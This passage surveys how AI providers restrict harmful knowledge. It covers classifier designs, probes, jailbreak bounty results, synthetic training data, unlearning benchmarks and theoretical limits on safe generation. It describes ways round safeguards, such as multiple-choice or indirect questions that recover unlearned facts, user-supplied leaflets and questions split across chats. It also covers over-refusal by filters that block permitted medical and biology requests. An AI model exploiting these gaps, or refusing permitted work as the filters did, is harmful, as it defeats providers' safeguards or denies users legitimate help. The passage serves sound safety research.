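Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that judges the answer together with the request. This took about 50% more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive first stage that screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the main classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one only leads to a second check. In their first two-stage system, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic.

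The final version uses a linear probe as the first stage. A probe takes the numbers the assistant has already produced inside its layers and computes a weighted sum of them:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the list of internal numbers for a token, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b in training. A higher z means a higher estimated risk of harm. Calculating z takes almost no extra computation because the assistant has already computed h. During training, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't count as strong evidence of harm.

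If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also checks the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes. A provider needs access to the model's internal numbers to use a probe, so a company that rents its assistant from another developer usually can't build one.

The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness is that one attack obtained answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

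| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers found 8 serious weaknesses in the three newer systems, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. These numbers are too small to rank the newer systems against each other. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the final version uses about a fortieth as much as the single classifier for whole exchanges.

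Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for a small part of the improvement. The protection is also incomplete, because expert attackers working outside the reward programme found jailbreaks that worked across the test questions on the two-stage system without a probe. They needed a lot of effort and automated tools to do so.

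### Checking examples that a model wrote

Anthropic could call on its own large models and outside experts. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, tested a cheaper process for organisations with only a task description and a few unlabelled examples. Their system has four steps:

1. A language model lists the ways in which cases can differ, such as how directly a reply recommends something, and suggests varied examples of each.
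2. It picks one of these and a label at random, then writes a difficult case that should only just deserve the label.
3. An "advocate" model defends the label to two judges, who can change their minds over two rounds. The system keeps the case only if both judges agree with the label.
4. If they don't, the first model rewrites the case using their objections, and the debate starts again. After a fixed number of failures, the system discards the case.

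Mazza and Levi used this to produce 1,000 training examples for each of four tasks. One task, deciding whether a text contained health advice, was close to the company's problem and started from 20 unlabelled examples. GPT-5-mini wrote the training examples and acted as the judges. The table shows accuracy on 200 texts labelled by people and 123 synthetic texts checked by a person.

| Classifier | Human-labelled texts | Synthetic texts |
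|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, given the policy | 73% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, given the policy | 80% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1, given the policy | 85% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained on the examples | 89% | 99% |

The trained model beat the larger GPT-4.1, but its lead on human-labelled texts was only about eight out of 200. On the other three tasks, it did about as well as GPT-5-mini or slightly better. The debate seems to improve accuracy a great deal. In one comparison, accuracy on human-labelled texts was 85% with the debate, 58% when Mazza and Levi kept every case without checking it, and 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own cases.

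Every classifier in the table also scored at least ten points higher on the synthetic texts. With only synthetic tests, the company could easily believe that its classifier misjudged 1% of messages when the true figure was closer to 11%.

A test at JPMorgan Chase, described in *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), gives another reason for caution. The team started with a written definition and a few hundred harmless queries from real users. One model wrote prohibited queries, and a second tried to tell them from the real ones. The second model's explanations helped improve the first model's instructions, which made the synthetic queries more realistic. The team trained small classifiers on the resulting data and tested them on real queries labelled by people.

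The classifier was 95% accurate at detecting attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, but only 76% accurate at detecting off-topic questions, slightly below the 77% that a filter would score by blocking nothing. On a measure that gives equal weight to both kinds of query, it scored 0.66, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2 with a prompt. Recognising a topic from its description may be harder than recognising a type of attack.

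### How a vague rule causes false refusals

Some disagreements about labels come from the rule itself. In one of the BARRED debates, the judges had to decide whether an explanation of vaccine adjuvants (ingredients that strengthen the immune response) counted as health advice. One judge first labelled it as advice, then changed the label because the text didn't recommend anything. The two models ended up agreeing, but the provider might have labelled the text differently.

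The company's rule would cause similar problems. Suppose the company gives a language model only the rule "The assistant must not tell a user how much of a medicine to take", and the model writes 1,000 requests for doses. The company then adds 1,000 harmless requests about poems, football and holidays. A classifier could separate the two groups perfectly by flagging every mention of medicine.

That classifier would block a student who asked why doctors weigh children before prescribing. It would also block "My son has swallowed ten tablets, what should I do?", which is a much more dangerous mistake. The assistant should tell that parent to call the emergency services or a poisons helpline, and the rule doesn't forbid this.

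A fuller policy would describe both sides of the boundary:

| Prohibited | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Naming an amount or how often to take it | Explaining what a medicine treats |
| Confirming or correcting a dose the user suggests | Explaining why doctors adjust doses |
| Calculating a dose from age or weight | Telling someone to get help after an overdose |
| Giving a real dose inside a story or code | Describing a character who takes medicine, with no amount |

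The language model can then write pairs of questions that differ only in the relevant way, such as "How much should my daughter take?" and "Who can tell me how much my daughter should take?" Someone still has to decide how to treat cases such as the maximum daily dose printed on a packet, but they can do so once, in the policy, before the classifier repeats a mistake thousands of times.

The permitted list also improves security. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without examples generated from their permitted list. Both versions also trained on ordinary harmless text, but adding the examples still improved attack detection by over 40%. This is probably because a classifier that gives harmless requests high scores needs a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through.

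Their permitted list for chemical weapons also included harmful requests about other subjects, such as making a fake ID. These examples taught the classifier to detect chemical weapons rather than anything that sounded criminal, and other safeguards handled the rest. The classifiers performed worse when these examples, the harmless chemistry requests or the harmless requests about other subjects were removed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier, similarly lists legitimate contexts to allow, such as journalism and victim support, alongside each prohibited behaviour.

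### What providers use now

In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Flagged requests go to a less capable model instead of being refused. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that over 95% of sessions never switched models, but describes the biology and cybersecurity filters as apparently quite sensitive.

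Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the biology filter in August. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could now get help understanding symptoms or laboratory results, but questions about virology, toxicology and designing molecules still went to the weaker model. Fable 5.1, released later, has the same biological safeguards.

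The 85% figure doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic checked that it would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish how often such research was flagged before and after the change. A narrower filter leaves a smaller margin for error, so a provider needs the miss rates as well as the 85% figure to judge whether the change was worthwhile.

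### Quick to change, but the knowledge stays

A few weeks is less time than it would take to filter the training data again and pretrain a new model. If the company wanted its rule to cover pets too, it could add a category to the policy and retrain a small classifier without changing the assistant. With a prompted checker, it could make the change the same afternoon. This speed helps when attackers keep finding new tricks, and when nobody can foresee every false refusal before launch.

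However, the assistant can still state the doses when the classifier is off, so the block works only where the company runs it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Better examples or a more accurate classifier would not have prevented this, because the classifier was not applied to those exchanges. Even when a classifier is running, a fault in the software around it can let prohibited text through. During the 2025 test, a programming error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which would be enough to state a dose.

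The company could make false alarms less harmful by copying Anthropic's fallback and sending flagged requests to a second model, pretrained without dosing information, instead of refusing them all. The student asking why doctors weigh children would still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and someone asking for a dose would reach a model that wasn't trained on it. The second model would still need refusal training to keep it from making up a dose, and any request the classifier missed would still go to the original assistant, which could give the real one.

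## Does a restriction reach knowledge its examples did not cover?

A test made in the same way as the training examples has the same gaps. If the language model that writes both the examples and the test never uses slang, a classifier could score 99% on the test and still miss every user who asks how many "blue ones" to take.

A test drawn from real examples can be just as narrow, for instance if the pharmacist marked only leaflets. Several recent studies of unlearning have therefore deliberately tested models on material that differs from the training examples.

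### Reversed and indirect questions

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a test called SUITE around four topics, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each topic has 25 facts to forget, and each fact has three kinds of question. One of the facts is that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff:

- A direct question names the shuttle and asks for the number of seconds.
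- A reversed question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was.
- An indirect question asks how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened, without naming the shuttle.

Each question has 15 versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training versions and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test versions, so a model couldn't pass by learning one writer's style. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't give the correct answer to any of the test versions.

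The team first used only direct questions, as an earlier benchmark did, to train a 3-billion-parameter model to forget the Challenger facts. The table shows the share of the 25 facts that the model still revealed. For the last column, the team also included reversed questions and a more varied retain set in the training.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reversed | Any question | Any question, fuller training |
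|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0% | 12% | 8% | 16% | 4% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 96% | 12% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 0% |

JensUn++ is the team's own method, which trains the model to refuse even when part of the answer is already written. Each fact counts for four percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the difference between direct and indirect questions was large for RMU. A provider that asked only direct questions would have concluded that RMU had worked, although indirect questions still drew out most of the facts.

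Indirect questions matter more to our company than reversed ones, because a user who wants a dose rarely starts with the dose and asks for the drug. Someone might ask how many tablets adults take of the painkiller developed from a willow-bark remedy, and get the dose of aspirin. Reversed questions are still useful as evidence of whether the model has lost the knowledge.

The fuller training improved forgetting with every method except RMU. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because the training now included reversed questions like those in the test. But the indirect questions stayed out of training, and the share of facts that the model revealed in answer to direct or indirect questions still fell from 28% to 12% with NPO, though only from 80% to 68% with RMU. A company with labelled leaflets could easily turn each marked dose into several kinds of question, but it would have to check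 that doing so improves the results of its unlearning method.

### Damage close to the topic

SUITE also tests knowledge that a model should have kept. These questions fall into 16 tiers of increasing distance from the topic. The nearest tier covers other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, while more distant tiers cover other accidents and space missions. The five most distant tiers appear only in the test. Other questions share a word with the topic, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep, or share a sentence pattern, such as one about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

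After training on direct questions only, four of the six methods that Peleg and colleagues compared reduced accuracy on the nearest tier from 44% to zero. General knowledge stayed within two points of 86% for every method except gradient ascent, so a general test would have missed the damage from the other methods. RMU disrupted answers whenever the word "Challenger" was capitalized, but not when it was lowercase. The model even produced nonsense when asked which letter in the word is the first to repeat.

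Drug names could cause the same trouble for the company. An assistant that has learned to react to the word "aspirin" may stop explaining what aspirin treats. The company should test for this before it looks at any general exam, using questions about the same drugs on topics other than dosage.

### Other formats

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) kept the facts the same and changed the task. Their benchmark, ORT, covers 200 famous people and four question formats. In a preliminary experiment with three formats, they measured the probability that a Llama 3 model gave the correct answer.

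| | Question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| Refusal training | 19.3% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5% | 39.5% | 57.2% |
| NPO | 24.5% | 36.1% | 57.5% |

Refusal training, which used questions and answers, cut the probability of a correct answer by 58% on questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank prompts and only 6% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO, which used ordinary text about each person, carried over better to fill-in-the-blank prompts but cut the probability of a correct multiple-choice answer by only about 20%.

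Ye and colleagues think the methods mostly learned to avoid particular tokens. If the prohibited fact is that Stephen King was born in 1947, training makes "1947" less likely but not the letter "A", which is all the model needs to pick the right option. Guessing also keeps multiple-choice scores from falling as far as the other scores. If there were four options, however, guessing would explain only a small part of the gap for refusal training.

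A user could exploit this by asking the company's assistant whether the dose is A) one tablet, B) two or C) four. The test should therefore include multiple-choice questions as well as open-ended ones.

Ye and colleagues propose instead editing the model so that it treats one concept as another. In their example, the model responds to "Stephen King" as if the user had written "Donald Trump". The edit carried over to new formats much better than the usual methods. But this method would be a bad way to restrict knowledge about medicines, because the assistant would confidently give the dose of a different drug.

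### Text that follows from the forget set

All of these tests need someone to write questions with known answers. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, generate test material from the forget set itself. Their method needs the forget set and the model as it was before unlearning:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. Have a language model rephrase sentences from the forget set repeatedly. Each round favours wording that the fine-tuned copy finds more likely, and pushes the sentence's internal representation further from the forget set.
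3. Keep only fluent sentences that became more likely after the fine-tuning and are still far from their 100 nearest neighbours in the forget set.

Training on the forget set made these sentences more likely, so the model must have generalised from the forget set to them. A provider that wants to remove the knowledge, and not just the exact text, would want unlearning to make both the forget set and these sentences less likely. About 100 such sentences are enough for a test.

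The team used NPO and RMU on three models and three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic comments and WMDP's biology texts. This produced 18 unlearned models, which they scored with seven common measures of forgetting. In 61.1% of cases, the average scores for the forget set and the generated sentences differed by more than half a standard deviation. The generated sentences mostly scored as less forgotten than the forget set.

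Jia and colleagues searched for sentences that would expose a weak measure, so that percentage doesn't apply to ordinary text. Two sets of sentences can also score differently for reasons unrelated to unlearning, such as style. But the result is a good reason to distrust a score based only on the texts used for unlearning.

The method would be less useful for finding doses that the company forgot to include. Fine-tuning on a leaflet about one drug makes rewordings of that leaflet more likely, but it teaches the model almost nothing about the dose of an unrelated drug. Testing for the omitted doses requires separate questions.

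### Other languages

Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether forgetting in one language carries over to others. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about recent events, written in ten languages, then used one language at a time to make it forget some of those facts. They paired each fact to be forgotten with a similar one to be kept, such as a fact about Hurricane Helene with one about Hurricane Milton.

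The table shows how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all ten languages.

| | To forget: same language | To forget: other languages | To keep: same language | To keep: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Never taught the facts to forget | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
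| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting carries over only partly to other languages, since scores there were higher than in the language used for unlearning. The averages don't look very worrying, however, because all six tested methods left the model with less overlap in other languages than a model that had never learned the facts.

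Some large failures don't show up in the averages. With gradient ascent and a retain term, unlearning in Bengali left an overlap of 0.52 on English questions, while unlearning in English left an overlap of only 0.01 on Bengali questions. A provider can't assume that unlearning that carries over from one language to another will also carry over in reverse.

NPO's damage to the facts it should have kept is a bigger problem. The model's score on these facts barely changed in the language used for unlearning, but roughly halved in other languages. The retain set was only in the language used for unlearning, which probably explains much of the difference. If the company used English leaflets and an English retain set to make its model unlearn doses, Spanish-speaking users might lose a lot of harmless medical information without the company noticing.

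All six methods also failed to restrict forgetting to a single language. The overlap in the other languages fell from 0.81 before unlearning to below 0.18 afterwards. A company that had to block a topic in only one of its markets would do better with a classifier, which it can switch on for some users.

Rewording the questions rarely brought the forgotten facts back, which seems to conflict with the earlier results on formats. But Shao and colleagues' rewordings were still ordinary questions, whereas Ye and colleagues changed the task. The model had also learned the facts recently, through fine-tuning, so it may have had fewer ways to recall them than facts learned from years of web text. SUITE's attacks, which included role-play, other tricks and some prompts in French and Spanish, together revealed at most two percentage points more of the facts.

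### Building a test from each kind of data

The company can use the same material to test a classifier or a model trained on filtered data. The data it holds determines where it gets this material.

| The company has | New question forms | Text derived from the forget set | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Turn the doses in marked leaflets into indirect and multiple-choice questions | Start from the marked leaflets | Translate prohibited and permitted examples together |
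| Unlabelled examples | Label a random sample first, because each question needs a known answer | Start from texts that are known to be on the topic | Find out which languages the corpus contains and sample each one |
| Only a description | Take doses from an independent reference book | Start from synthetic texts, which limits the test to what their writer knew | Have a different model write requests directly in each language |

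When the company has only a description of the prohibited knowledge, it should avoid having a language model write both the test questions and their answers. If that model gave the wrong dose for a drug, the test would mark the assistant's correct answer as wrong and count it as a sign of forgetting.

### Knowledge that a user supplies

Even a perfect test of what the assistant remembers doesn't measure what it can work out from information a user supplies. If a parent pastes in a leaflet that recommends 10 milligrams per kilogram and says their daughter weighs 18 kilograms, a model that never saw a dosing table can still answer 180 milligrams.

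Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this limits every method that removes knowledge. Language models can pick up a new task or concept from their prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Let M be the original model, M′ the model after removal, x a prohibited request and c some text that the user adds. The concern is that for a suitable c,

M′(c + x) ≈ M(x)

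The paper's example is a model that must not know about tigers. It has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The provider removes "tiger" completely but can't remove "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then describe a big striped cat, give it any name, and ask the model to reason about it.

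Retraining from scratch doesn't solve this, because a model that never saw the word "tiger" would still know about stripes. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a provider must also filter the model's inputs and outputs. They limit the argument to dangerous or forbidden content. Deleting someone's personal data at their request is still worthwhile, even though a user could type it in again.

The paper makes an argument without experiments, so it doesn't show how much text a user would need to supply. An attacker could supply a dose in one sentence, but would need much more text to replace everything a model had missed about virology, and would have to know which parts were missing. Someone who can supply the knowledge often already has most of what the restriction was meant to keep from them, though the model might still help by explaining or applying it.

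The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use hazardous information in this way, which is a reason to combine data filtering with a classifier, since the two fail in different situations. Data filtering can't stop the assistant from using a pasted leaflet, but a classifier that reads the whole exchange could detect the request for a dose. If the classifier is switched off, or someone downloads the weights and runs them without it, the filtered model still lacks the information. The combination leaves one gap, because a user can run the published weights privately and supply the leaflet.

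A search tool makes this gap easier to run into, because the assistant can fetch the leaflet itself. Shumailov and colleagues count anything a model can retrieve as available knowledge. The company would therefore have to apply its rule to search results as well as prompts.

A model can also be taught that certain knowledge is off limits. This requires the provider to foresee the harmful uses, and a refusal can give information to an attacker. If a model explains how to make nine chemicals but refuses to explain the tenth, the attacker learns which one is worth pursuing.

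### Permitted facts that add up to a prohibited one

A model may be able to work out the missing knowledge, so users don't always have to supply it. Bogen and colleagues point out that deleting data removes particular items, such as a scientific paper or a picture. A concept such as "how to make a toxic molecule" is spread across many items, most of them harmless, and no list of documents matches it exactly.

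The clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, although its training data contained no unlicensed pictures of him. The data did include people's own photographs, some of which probably came from trips to Disney World.

Texts can also combine to reveal prohibited knowledge in less obvious ways. Bogen and colleagues note that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Removing the whole course would prevent this but make the model useless for chemistry homework. Making a chemical also takes more than its formula, so the danger depends partly on the user's existing knowledge and skills.

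The company faces a milder version of this problem. Its assistant may say that a box holds 28 tablets and that a box lasts two weeks. Neither statement breaks the rule, but together they imply a dose of two tablets a day. A classifier that judges each answer separately would allow both. One that reads the whole conversation might catch the combination, unless the user asked the two questions in separate chats.

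Bogen and colleagues extend the point to requests that look harmless even in context. A user with most of a dangerous recipe may need only one detail about a reaction, and a model can't detect what else that user has. So restricting the model controls its answers but not what people do with them. Bogen and colleagues advise lawmakers to ask whether a provider made reasonable efforts, rather than expect a model that can do everything except one prohibited thing.

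This is a strong argument against promising perfect results, but it is of little use for estimating how much a restriction helps on average. A filtered model that can work out one dose in fifty is still much safer than one that recites all fifty, and a provider can only find out which it has by running experiments.

### Can anyone prove that a model will avoid harmful output?

Theorists have studied a simplified version of this question. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe learning to write as a game. A "language" in this game is any set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences. The game works as follows:

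1. There is a list of candidate languages, which may be infinitely long. Each language contains infinitely many strings. An opponent secretly chooses one of them, K.
2. At each step, the opponent reveals a string from K. Every string in K has to appear eventually.
3. The learner replies with a string that the opponent hasn't revealed. Nobody tells the learner whether the reply belongs to K.
4. The learner succeeds if, from some step onwards, all its replies belong to K.

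The learner can check whether a string belongs to any candidate, but it doesn't know which candidate is K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one method succeeds for every such list. This was surprising because Mark Gold had proved in 1967 that the learner can't, in general, work out which language the opponent chose.

A simplified version of their example shows why writing a valid string is easier than identifying the language. Let the strings be whole numbers, and let the candidate languages be "all numbers from 0 up", "all numbers from −1 up", "all numbers from −2 up" and so on, plus "all whole numbers". Whenever the learner guesses a language with a lowest number, the opponent can reveal the number just below that one. This can continue forever, so the learner may never settle on the right answer. But the learner can always reply with a positive number that hasn't appeared yet, which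 is correct whichever language the opponent chose.

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second secret language, H, which contains harmful strings. The opponent now reveals strings from both languages and labels each with the language it came from. Some strings may belong to both. The learner has to produce new strings from K∖H, the part of K that is not harmful. If this part is empty or finite, the learner has to signal that it can't continue.

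They proved that no method can do this for every pair of lists. A learner that always succeeded could also be used to identify K, which Gold had proved impossible in general. To compare two candidates, A and B, someone could tell the learner that A is the wanted language and B the harmful one. If all of A lies inside B, the learner can't produce a string in A but outside B. By running this check on every pair, someone could sort the candidates from smaller to larger and pick the smallest one that fits the strings seen so far, which would eventually be K.

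Knowing both languages completely doesn't solve the problem either. Anastasopoulos and colleagues proved that no program can always determine whether any safe strings remain, because such a program could also solve the halting problem, the unsolvable task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Even a learner that could get the answer would fail on some lists, because it wouldn't know which two languages the opponent had chosen.

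### How much does the proof matter for real models?

The result rules out a method that works for every conceivable topic, but a provider may still succeed on a particular one. Anastasopoulos and colleagues give the example of a harmful language made up of all strings that contain the word "bomb", which any program can avoid.

The paper also identifies cases where safe generation is possible, such as when only finitely many strings in K are harmful. The opponent must eventually reveal all of them, and the learner never repeats a revealed string, so an ordinary successful learner is safe from then on. A fixed list of prohibited sentences fits this case, but a rule against dosing advice doesn't, because people can word a dose in unlimited ways.

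In another possible case, every pairing of a candidate K with a candidate H leaves infinitely many safe strings. The learner can then be cautious about both by assuming the smallest K and the largest H that fit the evidence. This is closer to the company's situation, since any sensible reading of its rule permits infinitely many sentences about football. But a learner could succeed by writing *only* about football. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that even their original method may end up using an ever narrower part of the language. The company's problem is hard mostly because its model must also be useful, which this definition of success doesn't require.

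The game's labels also differ from the pharmacist's. They are always correct and eventually cover every harmful string, which no real provider can expect. But a string that the opponent marks as part of K may later turn out to be harmful, whereas the pharmacist's "permitted" label means that a text is safe. If the learner saw every permitted string and nothing else, those strings would be the target language, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem would apply as long as there were infinitely many of them. Perfect data filtering would put a provider in roughly this position, but real filters make mistakes.

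Another weakness of guarantees "in the limit" is that they allow any number of errors first. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, point out that a learner could produce invalid strings for a million steps and still count as successful. They found a method that makes at most log₂ N mistakes, rounded down, when there are N candidate languages, so at most nine for 1,000 candidates. Their bound covers ordinary generation, with no harmful language to avoid, and even one mistake may be too many for a provider worried about weapons.

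The number of examples needed can also be a problem. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* shows that generation can be infeasible even for simple kinds of formal language, although it is always possible in principle. Real language models avoid some of these difficulties because their training text isn't chosen by an opponent trying to mislead them, and because they can learn from how often things occur.

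Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that a broad definition of harm makes the task harder, and can make it impossible if the definition covers nearly everything the model might write. The company could get a guarantee by prohibiting only the exact sentences in the pharmacist's leaflets, but a user could then get the dose by asking for it in different words.
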